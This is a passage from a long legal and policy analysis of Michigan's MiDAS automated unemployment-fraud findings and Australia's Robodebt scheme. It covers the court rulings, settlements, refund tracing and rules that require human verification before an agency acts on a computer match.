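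Bankruptcy was another obstacle, because a person who files for it generally transfers her existing legal claims to the bankruptcy estate. Cahoo had listed her debt to the agency but not her possible claim against it, so Lawson ruled that she could not pursue the claim unless the bankruptcy trustee assigned it to her before trial. An unpaid fraud debt that helps push someone into bankruptcy can therefore also make it harder for her to sue over how the agency imposed the debt.

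### 2023: immunity for two supervisors

Moffet-Massey and Geskey appealed. On June 15, 2023, two of the three judges gave them qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote the opinion, which held that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were inadequate in these circumstances. The court did not decide whether they were constitutional.

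The majority said that it stood by the 2019 ruling but that the facts had changed. The evidence now showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were receiving at the time, and that the agency had sent notices and offered appeals months or years before the state refused new benefits or took any money.

*Goldberg* was therefore a poor fit, because it concerned people whose payments stopped before they had a hearing. The majority did not think it obvious that the same rule covered collecting benefits already paid, when recipients had been given notice and could appeal. It added that it would have reached the same result if employees had done every step by hand.

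The claimants also argued that the agency should have followed up when letters came back. The majority, citing *Jones*, found this argument stronger, but nobody had presented evidence that either supervisor was responsible for delivery or returned mail. Supervisors are personally liable only for their own conduct, so the argument could not succeed against these two.

The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and criticized the use of software to decide intent, the averaging of wages, and the size of the penalties and interest. If the agency had used MiDAS to cut off someone's current benefits without any process, the majority would have ruled against it again. But because the majority left the constitutional question open, the next official can still argue that no court has found forms like these unlawful.

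The immunity did not cover the contractors, because private companies that act for a state cannot claim it, although they can argue that they relied in good faith on existing law. Lawson had rejected that defense from FAST Enterprises, which had configured MiDAS, because state law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The claims against FAST and CSG, the agency's consultant, were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled.

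### Judge Batchelder's opinion

Judge Alice Batchelder agreed that Heathcote had waited too long, but would have let a jury hear the claims against the two supervisors. Unlike the majority, she thought the agency took the claimants' property when it issued the determinations, because these disqualified them and made them liable for repayment and a penalty. In her view, claimants could have sued immediately, without appealing to the agency or waiting to lose a refund.

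The choice of date changes the role of every other step:

| Step | Majority | Batchelder |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | One of several notices before the taking | The only notice before the taking |
| Determination notices | Further notice before the taking | The taking itself |
| Thirty days to object, then appeals | A chance to answer beforehand | A remedy afterwards |
| Refund or wages taken | The taking | A consequence that affects damages |

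If Batchelder is right about the date, the questionnaire had to meet the constitutional standard on its own. She thought a jury could find that it did not. Its title was a request for information about "possible ineligibility or disqualification", and by her reading the word "fraud" did not appear on it. It had no box a claimant could tick to say that she had expected benefits because she qualified for them.

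She also explained that three answers led to a fraud finding: needing the money, having someone else certify for the claimant, and having someone else file the claim. Four others, including confusion between net and gross pay, led to an overpayment finding without fraud. Only "other" took the case out of automatic decision-making. The form invited claimants to add a statement and evidence, but according to Batchelder, MiDAS ignored these unless the claimant had chosen "other". A claimant could therefore send a payslip that rebutted the accusation and still lose because of the box she had ticked.

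In Batchelder's account of the appeals, the agency printed a telephone number on its notices, but auditors found that over 90% of calls went unanswered. Claimants who did get a hearing arrived without the agency's information about their cases, because MiDAS was not accessible at the hearings and nobody had paper copies. Under those conditions, a claimant who appeals can talk to a person but may still not know what she has to disprove.

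Some details in Batchelder's opinion are less reliable. She wrote that MiDAS ran the whole investigation without any employee involved, although staff had opened the claimants' cases. In her example, a $400 overpayment grows to $3,232 through a fourfold penalty and four years of interest before the agency makes its finding. Mendyk's statement doesn't fit that method, because it listed only $691.15 in interest, although her benefits had ended almost two years earlier. That was about 2% of the $32,057 in benefits and penalties, or roughly two months' interest. These errors don't affect Batchelder's argument about when the taking happened.

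On that argument, she describes how MiDAS worked more accurately than the majority does. The agency mailed the software's findings to claimants as determinations, which became collectible debts after 30 days unless the claimant acted. No further review followed automatically, although the majority called the output an "internal fraud red flag" that marked people for further review.

The majority's view is easier to defend as a reading of immunity law. A reasonable official in 2014 could have believed that 30 days and several levels of appeal were enough, because courts had accepted imperfect notices when a hearing was available. This judgment concerns what the official should have known, so the forms could still be unconstitutional.

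### Whether a right to appeal is enough

The rulings leave a practical dispute over whether a right to appeal is enough to let an agency take someone's money when nobody has checked the claim against her and she may never have seen the notice.

There is a reasonable case that notice and a chance to object are enough. The claimant usually knows more about her work than the agency does, so asking her to object is an efficient way to find mistakes. An agency can't force people to read their mail, as Cahoo's unread letters show, and must rely on them to keep their addresses current. The majority also defended the agency's uninformative emails, which told people only to check their accounts. A healthcare provider may do the same to protect a patient's privacy.

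The comparison works less well for a former claimant, because a patient who has just had a test expects a result, while someone who stopped claiming two years ago has no reason to expect an accusation of fraud. An email can protect her privacy and still tell her that she must respond by a certain date to avoid owing money.

The best evidence on whether appeals worked comes from Michigan's own reviews. If judges affirmed the agency at the auditors' rate of 8% in all 4,955 fraud appeals from the automated period, about 4,560 ended in some other way. The agency later reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed:

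share that appeals caught = 4,560 ÷ (4,560 + 44,100) = about 9%

This estimate is rough because some appeals only sent a case back for another decision. But even if appeals had caught twice as many of the fraud findings that the agency or a judge did not uphold, they would have missed more than four-fifths of them.

Appeals failed to protect people because the claimant had to start them. A claimant had to receive the notice, understand it, realize that it was wrong and object within 30 days. Many honest people could fail at one of these steps. A check before the determination doesn't depend on the claimant acting first, so it can protect someone who has moved and doesn't receive the notice.

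Hearings are still necessary because wage records can't show what a claimant knew or meant. Claimants need a chance to explain themselves to someone who can change the result. Many of Michigan's claims were old, so the agency had time to try more than one way of reaching the people involved. Appeals are a good way to correct decisions that somebody has already examined, but they are a poor substitute for that examination.

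### Collection while an appeal is pending

A later class action in Michigan challenged the collection of pandemic unemployment benefits from people whose protests or appeals were still pending. Unlike Davison and Mendyk, these claimants had learned of the agency's decision and objected to it. The settlement includes a $55 million fund.

The 2023 majority relied on claimants being able to object and appeal before the state took anything. If an agency collects while an appeal is pending, even a claimant who reads every letter and meets every deadline can lose the money before anyone rules on her appeal. She may get it back if she wins, but she still has to pay her rent in the meantime.

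Waiting to collect until an appeal is decided costs the state money, since some people will appeal only to delay payment and may have less money by the time they lose. The agency can reduce that cost by deciding appeals faster. It can already tell which debts not to collect yet, because the protests are in its own files.

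## Undoing a wrong debt in every system that copied it

A claimant can win an appeal and still have wages garnished. Jason Doss, a Ford worker in suburban Detroit, told Bridge Magazine that he had won a case against the Michigan agency before an administrative law judge, over what seemed to be the same benefits. In March 2015 the agency started taking a quarter of his pay, and its website listed his debt as $84,000.

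On January 11, 2017, a federal judge ordered the agency to suspend collection from thousands of people it had accused of fraud. Over the next three and a half weeks, the agency took another $605.84 from Doss in three deductions. This may not have violated the order, which gave the agency 45 days to comply. By the third deduction, the agency had taken more than $14,000 from him and still wanted nearly $70,000, almost all of it penalties and interest.

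Reversing a determination changes the agency's case file, but the employer's payroll office works from a separate garnishment order and will keep deducting money until someone withdraws the order.

### Where the debt goes

Suppose the agency reverses its finding against Dana, the invented shop worker, after her $2,760 debt has spread as far as it can. Each office that acted on the debt needs a different message:

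| Where the debt is | What remains after the reversal | What the agency needs to send |
|---|---|---|
| Collection account | A balance, with interest still growing | A recalculated balance and an order to stop all collection |
| State and federal tax authorities | A request to take her next refund | A withdrawal of the request, and instructions for any refund already on its way |
| Employer | A garnishment order | A release with a date on which deductions must end |
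| Bankruptcy court | The agency's claim, and perhaps a complaint alleging fraud | A withdrawn or corrected claim, with notice to the trustee |
| Credit file | A bad debt, if the agency or a collector reported one | A deletion request to every credit bureau that received the report |
| Future benefit claims | A fraud status or a planned deduction from new benefits | A corrected status, and a fresh look at any claim the agency refused because of it |

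Prosecutors may also need to be notified. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public (2017).

Correcting the copies does not reverse the decisions that other staff made because of them. Nancy DeRocco, a credit card processing worker in Sterling Heights, asked the Michigan agency to waive her debt for hardship while it was garnishing her wages. The agency replied that it could not, because the overpayment "was established due to fraud". If the agency later withdrew the fraud finding, it would also have to reconsider the waiver, and staff would know to do that only if the refusal was linked to the finding.

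### What a traceable correction needs

A traceable correction is a reversal that the agency can follow from the original determination to every record and seizure that came from it. It has four parts.

Every copy of a debt needs a link to the determination that created it, such as a case number that appears on the balance, the intercept request and the garnishment order. A person's name is not enough, because one person can have several determinations. Hyon Pak received four fraud determinations in one day, and an agency that reversed only one of them would need to know which part of his balance to remove.

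The order to stop collecting should go out as soon as the agency reverses the finding, before anyone has worked out the refund. The agency can resume collecting if some of the debt turns out to be valid, but a claimant who misses a rent payment because collection continued can't recover as easily.

The refund has to cover money taken by every route:

refund = refunds and wages taken + benefits withheld + other payments − any overpayment still owed

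Suppose an agency decides it overpaid someone $1,000, adds a $4,000 fraud penalty and collects $3,000. If a reviewer cancels only the fraud finding, the refund is $2,000. If the reviewer also cancels the overpayment finding, the refund is $3,000. Interest on the money would be extra.

Finally, each office has to confirm that it has acted. In an invented example, six offices each have a 95% chance of acting on a correction. The chance that all six act is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so about one reversed debt in four would remain in at least one office's records. If the agency sends a second notice to any office that doesn't confirm, and that notice works equally well, each office's chance rises to 99.75% and the chance for all six to about 98.5%. This calculation assumes that the offices fail independently, and a wrong address in the agency's own file would make both notices fail.

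The agency also needs to confirm that people receive their refunds. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) describes how the governor and attorney general asked the public in February 2019 to help find about 500 people who had not claimed theirs. The state at least knew who these people were, but more than three years had passed since the agency switched off automated fraud findings.

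### How Michigan came to reopen its cases

At first, agency spokesman Ken Silfven told WDET that state law barred Michigan from re-examining cases more than a year old. Under that reading, the agency had six years to accuse someone of fraud but only one to correct a mistaken finding. Federal labor officials answered that the limit didn't apply, because Michigan had been violating federal law when it made the accusations. The state stood to lose $100 million in federal funding if it refused to reopen the cases.

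Time limits on reopening decisions also protect claimants from an agency that changes its mind years later. That is a good reason to limit new accusations, but a weak reason to block a correction in the claimant's favor.

The agency reviewed its first group of cases with the Labor Department in 2016. Claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organization, had sued in federal court to stop the automated findings, and the agency settled that case, *Zynda*, in early February 2017. The settlement ended income spreading and required the agency to review every computer-generated fraud case and to give people notice and a chance to respond before collecting.

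The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists other terms. The agency would make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send fraud determinations by mail as well as email, and obtain employers' wage records that showed which week the pay was for. It would also delay collection while a fraud determination was under appeal. The agency said the terms put in writing what it had been doing since August 2015, but a claimant could now hold it to them.

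The agency described its promise to delay collection as covering only fraud determinations. In the later class action over pandemic benefits, a judge had to order a pause in collecting overpayments. He lifted the pause in May 2025 when he approved the final settlement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

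The *Zynda* settlement did more to stop and review debts than to trace the money. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer in a separate case against the agency, welcomed it but told Bridge Magazine that garnishments were continuing and that the state had not accounted for money it might have wrongly seized in 2016. If the agency had been able to match every seizure to a determination, it would already have had a record of that money.

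At the time of the settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 people. David Blanchard, the claimants' lead lawyer, expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By the time the agency finished in August 2017, it had reviewed 62,784 unappealed cases. Another 4,955 had been resolved on appeal, bringing the total to 67,739 cases involving 49,910 people.

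By 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people whose fraud findings it had reversed. That averages about $520 each, much less than the debts of claimants like Doss. Much of the money the agency billed was never collected, and a person cleared of fraud could still owe the overpayment. Refunds also varied widely. Kevin Grifka, an electrician whose wages the agency had spread over a whole quarter, lost a federal tax refund of about $8,500. He got everything back in the summer of 2015, in six or seven separate checks.

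### *Bauserman* and the six-month limit

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the class action in which Lord represented the claimants, concerned whether the state had to pay for the harm in addition to refunding what the agency took. Grant Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015, according to court records filed with the Michigan Supreme Court (2021).

The state argued that the claims were too late, and an appeals court dismissed the case in July 2017. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived it, but only for people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. That cutoff is six months before the lawsuit was filed, which is the time state law allows for making this kind of claim against the state.

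Counting from the first seizure was better for claimants than counting from the determination, because many of them never saw the determination, while people usually notice a smaller paycheck. But the rule shut out people who had been losing money the longest. Kristen Mendyk's first seizure came in May 2014, so later seizures would not have brought her into the class. Doss noticed his first garnished paycheck in March 2015, and a few days could have decided whether he qualified.

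In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. The majority reasoned that courts can enforce constitutional rights by awarding money, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to the Legislature or the Legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting justices thought the Legislature, not the courts, should decide whether people can claim such damages.

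The dissenters' position has practical advantages, because a legislature can weigh compensation against the rest of the budget and could have included the people whom the six-month limit excluded. But Michigan's Legislature had not set up a compensation scheme in the seven years since the lawsuit began. An appeal within the benefit system could cancel a finding and return the money, but it couldn't compensate someone for an eviction that the seizure had caused. The Legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement in September 2022, two months after the ruling, which suggests that the prospect of damages mattered.

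The parties announced the settlement that October. The Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Why about 3,200 people received awards

MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) gives the numbers at each stage:

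| Stage | People | Share of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected, by the agency's initial estimate | about 40,000 | 100% |
| Eligible for the settlement | 8,205 | 21% |
| Filed a claim | 3,206 | 8% |
| Due a hardship award | 969 | 2% |

About 86% of the gap between 40,000 and 3,206 arose at the eligibility stage. MIRS attributes this to the 2019 ruling, which excluded both people whose money the state had first taken before March 9, 2015, and people from whom the state had never taken anything. The figures don't separate these two groups.

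The other 14% of the gap consists of 4,999 people who were eligible but did not file. Some had probably moved, and others may have thought that the earlier refund was all they could get. The mediator had access to records of how much the state had seized and how much it had already refunded. The state could perhaps have used those records to pay for financial losses without waiting for a form, and asked for claims only from people who had suffered further hardship.

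The fund had grown to nearly $21 million with interest. After legal and other fees, $13.2 million remained: $8.8 million for economic losses and $4.4 million for hardship. MIRS reports an average economic award of $1,923 and a total of $5 million, but 3,206 awards of that size would cost about $6.2 million. The $5 million total fits the size of the fund better and implies an average of about $1,560. Each person also received a supplement of $1,139, which brings the average to about $2,700. The hardship awards averaged another $4,131.

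Lord said every eligible class member would receive more than 100% of what the state had seized. Michael Pitt, from the same law firm, told Bridge Michigan that they would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses". That is a bigger claim, because the awards can exceed the amount seized and still not cover someone's losses from a bankruptcy.

The settlement also depended on earlier findings. Nakeya Brown told the settlement judge that the IRS had first taken her refund in April 2015, after the cutoff. But an administrative law judge had found her ineligible for benefits because she had quit her job, which she denied. The settlement judge said he had no authority to change that finding. He had better reason to rely on it than on a default finding, because it followed a hearing.

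### Robodebt refunds and the first settlement

Australia corrected its benefit debts in bulk. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$1,970 each. The government promised to withdraw all the debts and repay the money, and by the time of the first class-action settlement it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had recovered.

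The court also declared that decisions based solely on averaged tax data were invalid, and the government agreed not to raise or collect such debts again. This was efficient because one ruling covered every debt with the same defect, so people didn't each have to prove what they had earned. It worked only because the government could tell which debts came from averaging.

The government paid a further $112 million. After $8.4 million in legal costs, that left at most about $263 per person for the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that each payment was simple interest for every day the person had been without the money, plus an added amount.

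About 202,000 other class members received nothing from this settlement because the government had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or other information they supplied. Their debts had a better factual basis, although a Robodebt letter had prompted many of the calculations. The judge thought their claims would probably fail at trial. About 52,000 people with averaged debts also received nothing because they had never paid anything towards those debts.

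### The second Robodebt settlement

In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had lacked. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to reopen the settlement so they could sue for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official acted unlawfully and knew of, or was reckless about, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm.

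A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, although the government settled without admitting liability.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 approval and approved the new agreement on June 23, 2026. People can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Those who paid a debt based wholly on averages, or more than they owed after a recalculation, can receive $1,750 without further proof. Others with averaged debts can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. This group includes people who got nothing in 2021 because the government had recalculated their debts from other information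 and they had paid no more than the new amount. Class members whose debts were never based on averages still receive nothing.

Both sums are at the top of the ranges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Beach also awarded the litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, $35 million instead of the $71.25 million proposed in the notice, which left more for claimants. The funder took the dispute to an appeals court in August 2026 (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

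As in Michigan, people had to come forward. About 116,000 had registered by the March 2026 deadline. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, gives about 125,000, which probably includes late registrations. At most, about 29% of the people with averaged debts registered. Anyone who neither registered nor opted out gave up the right to sue over the same debt, and any compensation left at the end goes back to the government. It is hard to assess people individually without registration, but the government already knew whose money it had taken.

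As of October 2026, Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, expected to make the fixed payments between that month and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The firm expected to start paying individual claims in mid-2028. The only class compensation that had definitely reached people by October 2026 was the roughly $112 million distributed in 2022.

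Other government systems could have taken back some of the compensation, which under normal rules may be taxable and may reduce benefits. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes legal changes to prevent this, including an income tax exemption that the government plans to legislate by mid-2027. But Services Australia still tells people on benefits to report changes in their bank balances and assets, so a claimant who saves her payment might need a benefit officer to check how it affects her.

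The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about $2.4 billion, but that includes $1.76 billion in withdrawn debts, about $1 billion of which people had never paid. The cash returned or promised to affected people is about $1.3 billion ($751 million + $112 million + $475 million), before deductions for legal and funding costs.

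### Losses that a refund leaves

DeRocco filed for bankruptcy in October 2015. The court reduced the $11,933.57 she then owed the agency to just over $3,300, payable at $200 a month. According to Bridge Magazine, she might not recover those payments even if the *Bauserman* lawsuit succeeded, because they could be considered voluntary. She said the garnishment had pushed her "right over the edge". The amounts come from documents, but the claim that the garnishment caused her bankruptcy rests mainly on her account. Confirming it would require information about her other debts and her income before the garnishment.

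The 969 hardship awards are the best count of such harm in Michigan. They cover events such as bankruptcies and evictions, but MIRS doesn't give a separate number for either. They went to 30% of the people who filed claims. That rate can't be applied to all 40,000 people affected, because people who had lost their homes had more reason to file. The count also leaves out everyone who was ineligible.

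Lost time is much less well documented. Grifka took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's office three times, and Doss called five or ten times before anyone answered. Neither agency appears to have recorded the hours people spent this way. Legal fees are easier to prove. Robert Nevins, who drove heavy equipment for the city of Lansing, paid a lawyer $2,000 and won an order for the return of $6,000 in garnished wages.

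The new Australian settlement covers more of these losses. An individual assessment can include other financial losses, up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness if there is medical evidence. One objector argued that people in severe hardship often could not afford to see a doctor at the time, so they have no records. The administrator can decide on the balance of probabilities, but this only helps people who have some evidence.

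The gravest losses are deaths. Beach wrote, without giving a number, that there were many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. The settlement lets some people close to those who died claim for their own psychiatric illness. Many accounts of bankruptcy, divorce and illness are untested claims made to reporters or in objections to the settlements. The individual assessments will require evidence for each loss, so they could provide the first large set of checked cases, though only for people who registered.

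## Rules that require verification before action

Refunds and settlements reach people years after they lost the money, if at all. A rule that requires an agency to check a flag before acting on it can prevent the loss. The United States has had such a rule for federal benefits since Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, about 25 years before MiDAS went live.

### The US computer matching law

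The main protection is in title 5, section 552a(p) of the U.S. Code. It applies when an agency compares computer files to decide whether someone qualifies for a federal benefit, or to recover money from someone who received one. The agency may not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny a payment because of the match, or take any other adverse action, until it has independently verified the information. It must also send the person its findings, tell her that she can contest them, and wait for the response period to end. That period is 30 days unless the program has its own deadline.

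To verify information under this law, the agency has to investigate and confirm what it relies on, including the amount of any income, whether the person really had the use of it, and the period in which she had it. Dana's quarterly wage total would meet the first two requirements, since the shop did pay her $2,600, but neither it nor an averaged wage would meet the third.

Dana's case would not fall under this law if she claimed ordinary state benefits and the state used only its own wage records. The federal programs the law covers include unemployment benefits for former federal employees and service members, disaster unemployment assistance and temporary federal extensions, according to the Department of Labor. States must also follow the law when they use the national directory of new hires, even for ordinary claims, because the federal department that runs the directory requires it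 for access.

Congress allowed two exceptions. An agency can act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety. It can also skip verification if a Data Integrity Board, a panel of a federal agency's own senior officials, approves. The board must decide that the match contains only the identities of people another agency pays and the amounts it pays them, and that this information is very likely to be accurate. The second exception is sensible because the paying agency knows firsthand what it has paid. It doesn't have the same direct knowledge of whether a person is a fugitive or meant to mislead it, so a copied fraud label would not qualify.

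The definition of a matching program leaves larger gaps. An agency that compares only its own files is exempt unless it is acting against federal employees. A US federal agency could therefore match an internal fraud register like the Dutch one against its own benefit file and stop someone's payments without breaking this particular rule. Matches used to intercept tax refunds are also largely exempt, although some intercept programs qualify only if they are found to have similar safeguards of their own. Since 2010 the law has also exempted fraud matches by the federal health department and its inspector general.

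The law defines an "individual" as a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident, so it does not protect people who live and work in the country on temporary visas.

### The Labor Department's broader rules

States must follow the U.S. Department of Labor's rules to receive federal grants for running their unemployment programs. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) requires staff to verify every match, whether or not the matching law covers it. The state must also gather the relevant facts after an outside tip. If the claimant's account conflicts with other information, the state must contact her again, tell her about the conflict and let her rebut it. Michigan's MiDAS questionnaires could not have met this requirement because they left out the facts behind the suspicion.

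Before a state decides that someone was overpaid, it must let her see and answer the information against her, though it doesn't have to hold a full hearing. Under the department's later questions and answers, a state that can't find a claimant must make reasonable attempts to reach her, by email or telephone if it has those details, and record the attempts in the file. The department considers extra steps particularly important when the claimant's benefit year has ended, as it had in most of the Michigan cases described earlier.

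The same document permits averaging, but over much shorter periods than Michigan used. Suppose an employer reports that Dana earned $800 in a four-week pay period, and neither of them supplies weekly figures when asked again. The state may then count $200 for each week, because the pay period is no longer than a month. It must take her starting date into account and give her a chance to correct the result. This can still put wages in the wrong week, but it can't move them from January to March. A state may also calculate weekly pay from an annual salary if it knows when the person started and whether she worked full time that week.

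Two of the department's answers give claimants less protection. If a state's own law allows only seven days to respond to a match, those seven days replace the matching law's 30. That may be reasonable for someone who is claiming now, but is hard to defend for a claim that ended years ago. When an agency makes an obvious mistake, such as loading the same week's benefit onto a debit card twice, it may correct the error before telling the claimant. This is harmless if the mistake really is obvious, because the agency's own payment records prove it. The claimant still gets an explanation afterwards and can appeal.

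The U.S. Department of Labor's web page for *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16* lists the letter as active and gives no end date.

### The 2015 dispute with Michigan

The letter came out during the department's dispute with Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director of Michigan's agency. A department official had warned her by email in September that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She had answered that her staff "spent countless hours combing through" federal manuals without finding such a limit.

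On October 1 the department sent its letter, worded much like the email, to every state. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the department made a formal finding against the agency in November, and the agency again denied, in a response signed by Moffet-Massey, that federal rules limited its use of auto-adjudication.

Stephen Geskey drafted that response, although he testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud. The two positions are compatible, because an official can believe a practice is legal but unwise.

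The agency had a fair point about wording. The department described its letter as a reminder of existing law, but it derived the ban on automated fraud findings from a general duty to investigate before deciding. A state official could have read that duty in 2013 without realizing it ruled out a particular kind of software. Moffet-Massey also argued that nobody had used auto-adjudication in this way before, and that her staff therefore had no reason to think it was prohibited.

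But the general duty alone prohibited default findings of fraud, whether a person or software made them. The agency's argument applies only to the narrower charge that it should not have used software.

### Michigan's statute

Michigan legislator Roger Victory introduced a bill on October 13, 2015, less than two weeks after the federal letter. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* describes its aim as preventing sanctions when no human in the agency has examined evidence of an intentional violation. The law took effect on April 9, 2017. By then, the agency had promised similar reforms in the *Zynda* settlement.

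Section 62(f) of the *Michigan Employment Security Act* now bars the agency from finding that a claimant intentionally misled it "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in information from the claimant or the employer. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional.

The second requirement, the duty to examine the facts, is more useful because it applies even where the agency could argue that the first does not. For example, the agency might argue that a discrepancy plus an unanswered questionnaire is more than a discrepancy alone, or that a flag from a police or tax database doesn't involve information from the claimant or the employer.

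The protection that duty gives depends on what counts as examining. The section doesn't list records the employee must see, set a minimum effort to contact the claimant, or require a note of what the employee looked at. An employee who looks only at an empty reply field has arguably examined the facts in the file, although that is not an independent check.

Section 62(f) also covers only intent, so the agency could still use software to calculate an ordinary overpayment, subject to the federal limits. But the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) held that when the agency reopens benefits it has already paid and demands them back, it must begin with an original determination. The claimant can then ask the agency to reconsider that determination before it becomes final.

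Amendments that took effect on July 17, 2026 add a check at the collection stage. Before the agency starts to recover an overpayment, it must consider whether the claimant qualifies for either of two waivers, even if she hasn't applied. One covers the agency's own clerical errors. The other covers a claimant who made an honest mistake in reporting her wages, if her employer either didn't provide figures when asked or provided inaccurate ones that led to the overpayment. The agency must then send her a notice that includes its decision on each waiver, the weeks affected and her right to appeal. If it lacks the information to decide, it must tell her what it needs.

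The change partly settles who should bear the cost when an employer doesn't answer. The previous version of the section, also published by the Michigan Legislature, had the same two waivers, but they generally didn't apply to money the claimant had already repaid. The new waivers reach back to around the time of the error. A third waiver, for people with low incomes, still requires an application, but FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment law changes in effect* (2026) reported that claimants can now apply more often.

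The agency cannot grant any of these waivers to someone it has found to have committed fraud. Suppose a claimant is overpaid $1,000 because she confused gross with net pay and her employer ignored the agency's letters. If the agency accepts that she made an honest mistake, it may have to waive most or all of the debt. If it decides she meant to mislead it, she owes $2,000 at the current penalty for a first instance. The new law therefore makes checking intent more important.

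The section also leaves room for accusations about old claims. It gives the agency three years to demand repayment in a fraud case, but lifts that limit if the claimant actually made an intentional false statement. Read literally, the limit protects only people who didn't commit fraud, and they may have to prove that with payslips they no longer have.

### MiUI, the replacement for MiDAS

Michigan is replacing MiDAS and its online claims portal with MiUI, a system it hired Deloitte to build. In 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency expected MiUI to be fully working in 2025. The tax functions opened in February 2026, according to the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026). The benefit functions were due on November 9, according to MICPA's *Michigan UIA Plans MiUI Phase Two Launch for Nov. 9* (2026), a notice for the state's accountants. They launched after a week-long shutdown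 while officials moved records and claimant data, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*.

Jason Palmer, director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, said that MiUI would improve fraud prevention. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) had earlier promised "robust anti-fraud measures" and more matches against state and federal databases. Both statements are about detecting fraud, and neither specifies what an employee has to check after MiUI flags someone or whether the software can move a case forward without that check. Section 62(f) applies regardless of what the software can do, but a state law also required people to examine claims when MiDAS was in use.

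Claimants now certify their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks, which may produce better source records. They report their earnings sooner after the work, when they are more likely to have the payslip at hand.

The launch was also a small test of how the agency handles wrong flags. People who couldn't file during the shutdown could file afterwards without a penalty, but Palmer warned that they "might get a notice saying that it's late" and said staff would work through these cases. The agency knew the notices would be wrong, because its own shutdown had caused the delay. A better design would have kept the system from marking anyone late for that week, so that no claimant's record depended on an employee correcting it in time.

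### The case against more checking

Officials have serious reasons to resist more checks. Employers don't always answer within the seven to ten days that a state has to settle a doubt about a current claim. Checking also takes staff, and organized criminals can empty an account while an examiner waits for a payslip.

The coronavirus pandemic provides the best evidence for this view. At the peak, Michigan received 77 times as many claims per week as it had on average before the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its response to state auditors, cites an estimate that $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion went to claims filed from March to October 2020 that probably involved imposters. It also cites a federal figure of more than $76 billion in benefits probably paid to fraudsters nationally.

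According to the response, a programming error from April 5 to May 19, 2020 let people file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before the state's fraud filter examined the claim. The agency had also moved its entire Investigations Division to other work on March 28, and no investigators returned until May 22.

In a harsher account, Jason Woolford, a state representative who leads an oversight subcommittee, says the governor's administration deliberately switched off fraud detection to pay people faster (Rajkovic, 2026, *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud*). He also puts payments to people under 15, people over 80 and prisoners at $10.2 billion. That figure is not comparable with the agency's estimate of imposter fraud. An 82-year-old cashier can lose her job and qualify for benefits, so an age over 80 is a reason to check a claim but doesn't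 prove fraud.

The pandemic losses are a strong argument for checking applicants' identities before the first payment. Giving an imposter 30 days' warning would be pointless if the state kept paying him during that time. The rules allow an identity check first because the presumption of continued eligibility applies only to people the state has already found eligible.

Imposter payments are a weak argument for billing people years later without checking the source records. An imposter uses someone else's name, so the state may intercept the identity theft victim's tax refund. Late collection also recovers little. By late 2023 the agency had recovered $90.6 million, or about 3% of the estimated imposter payments.

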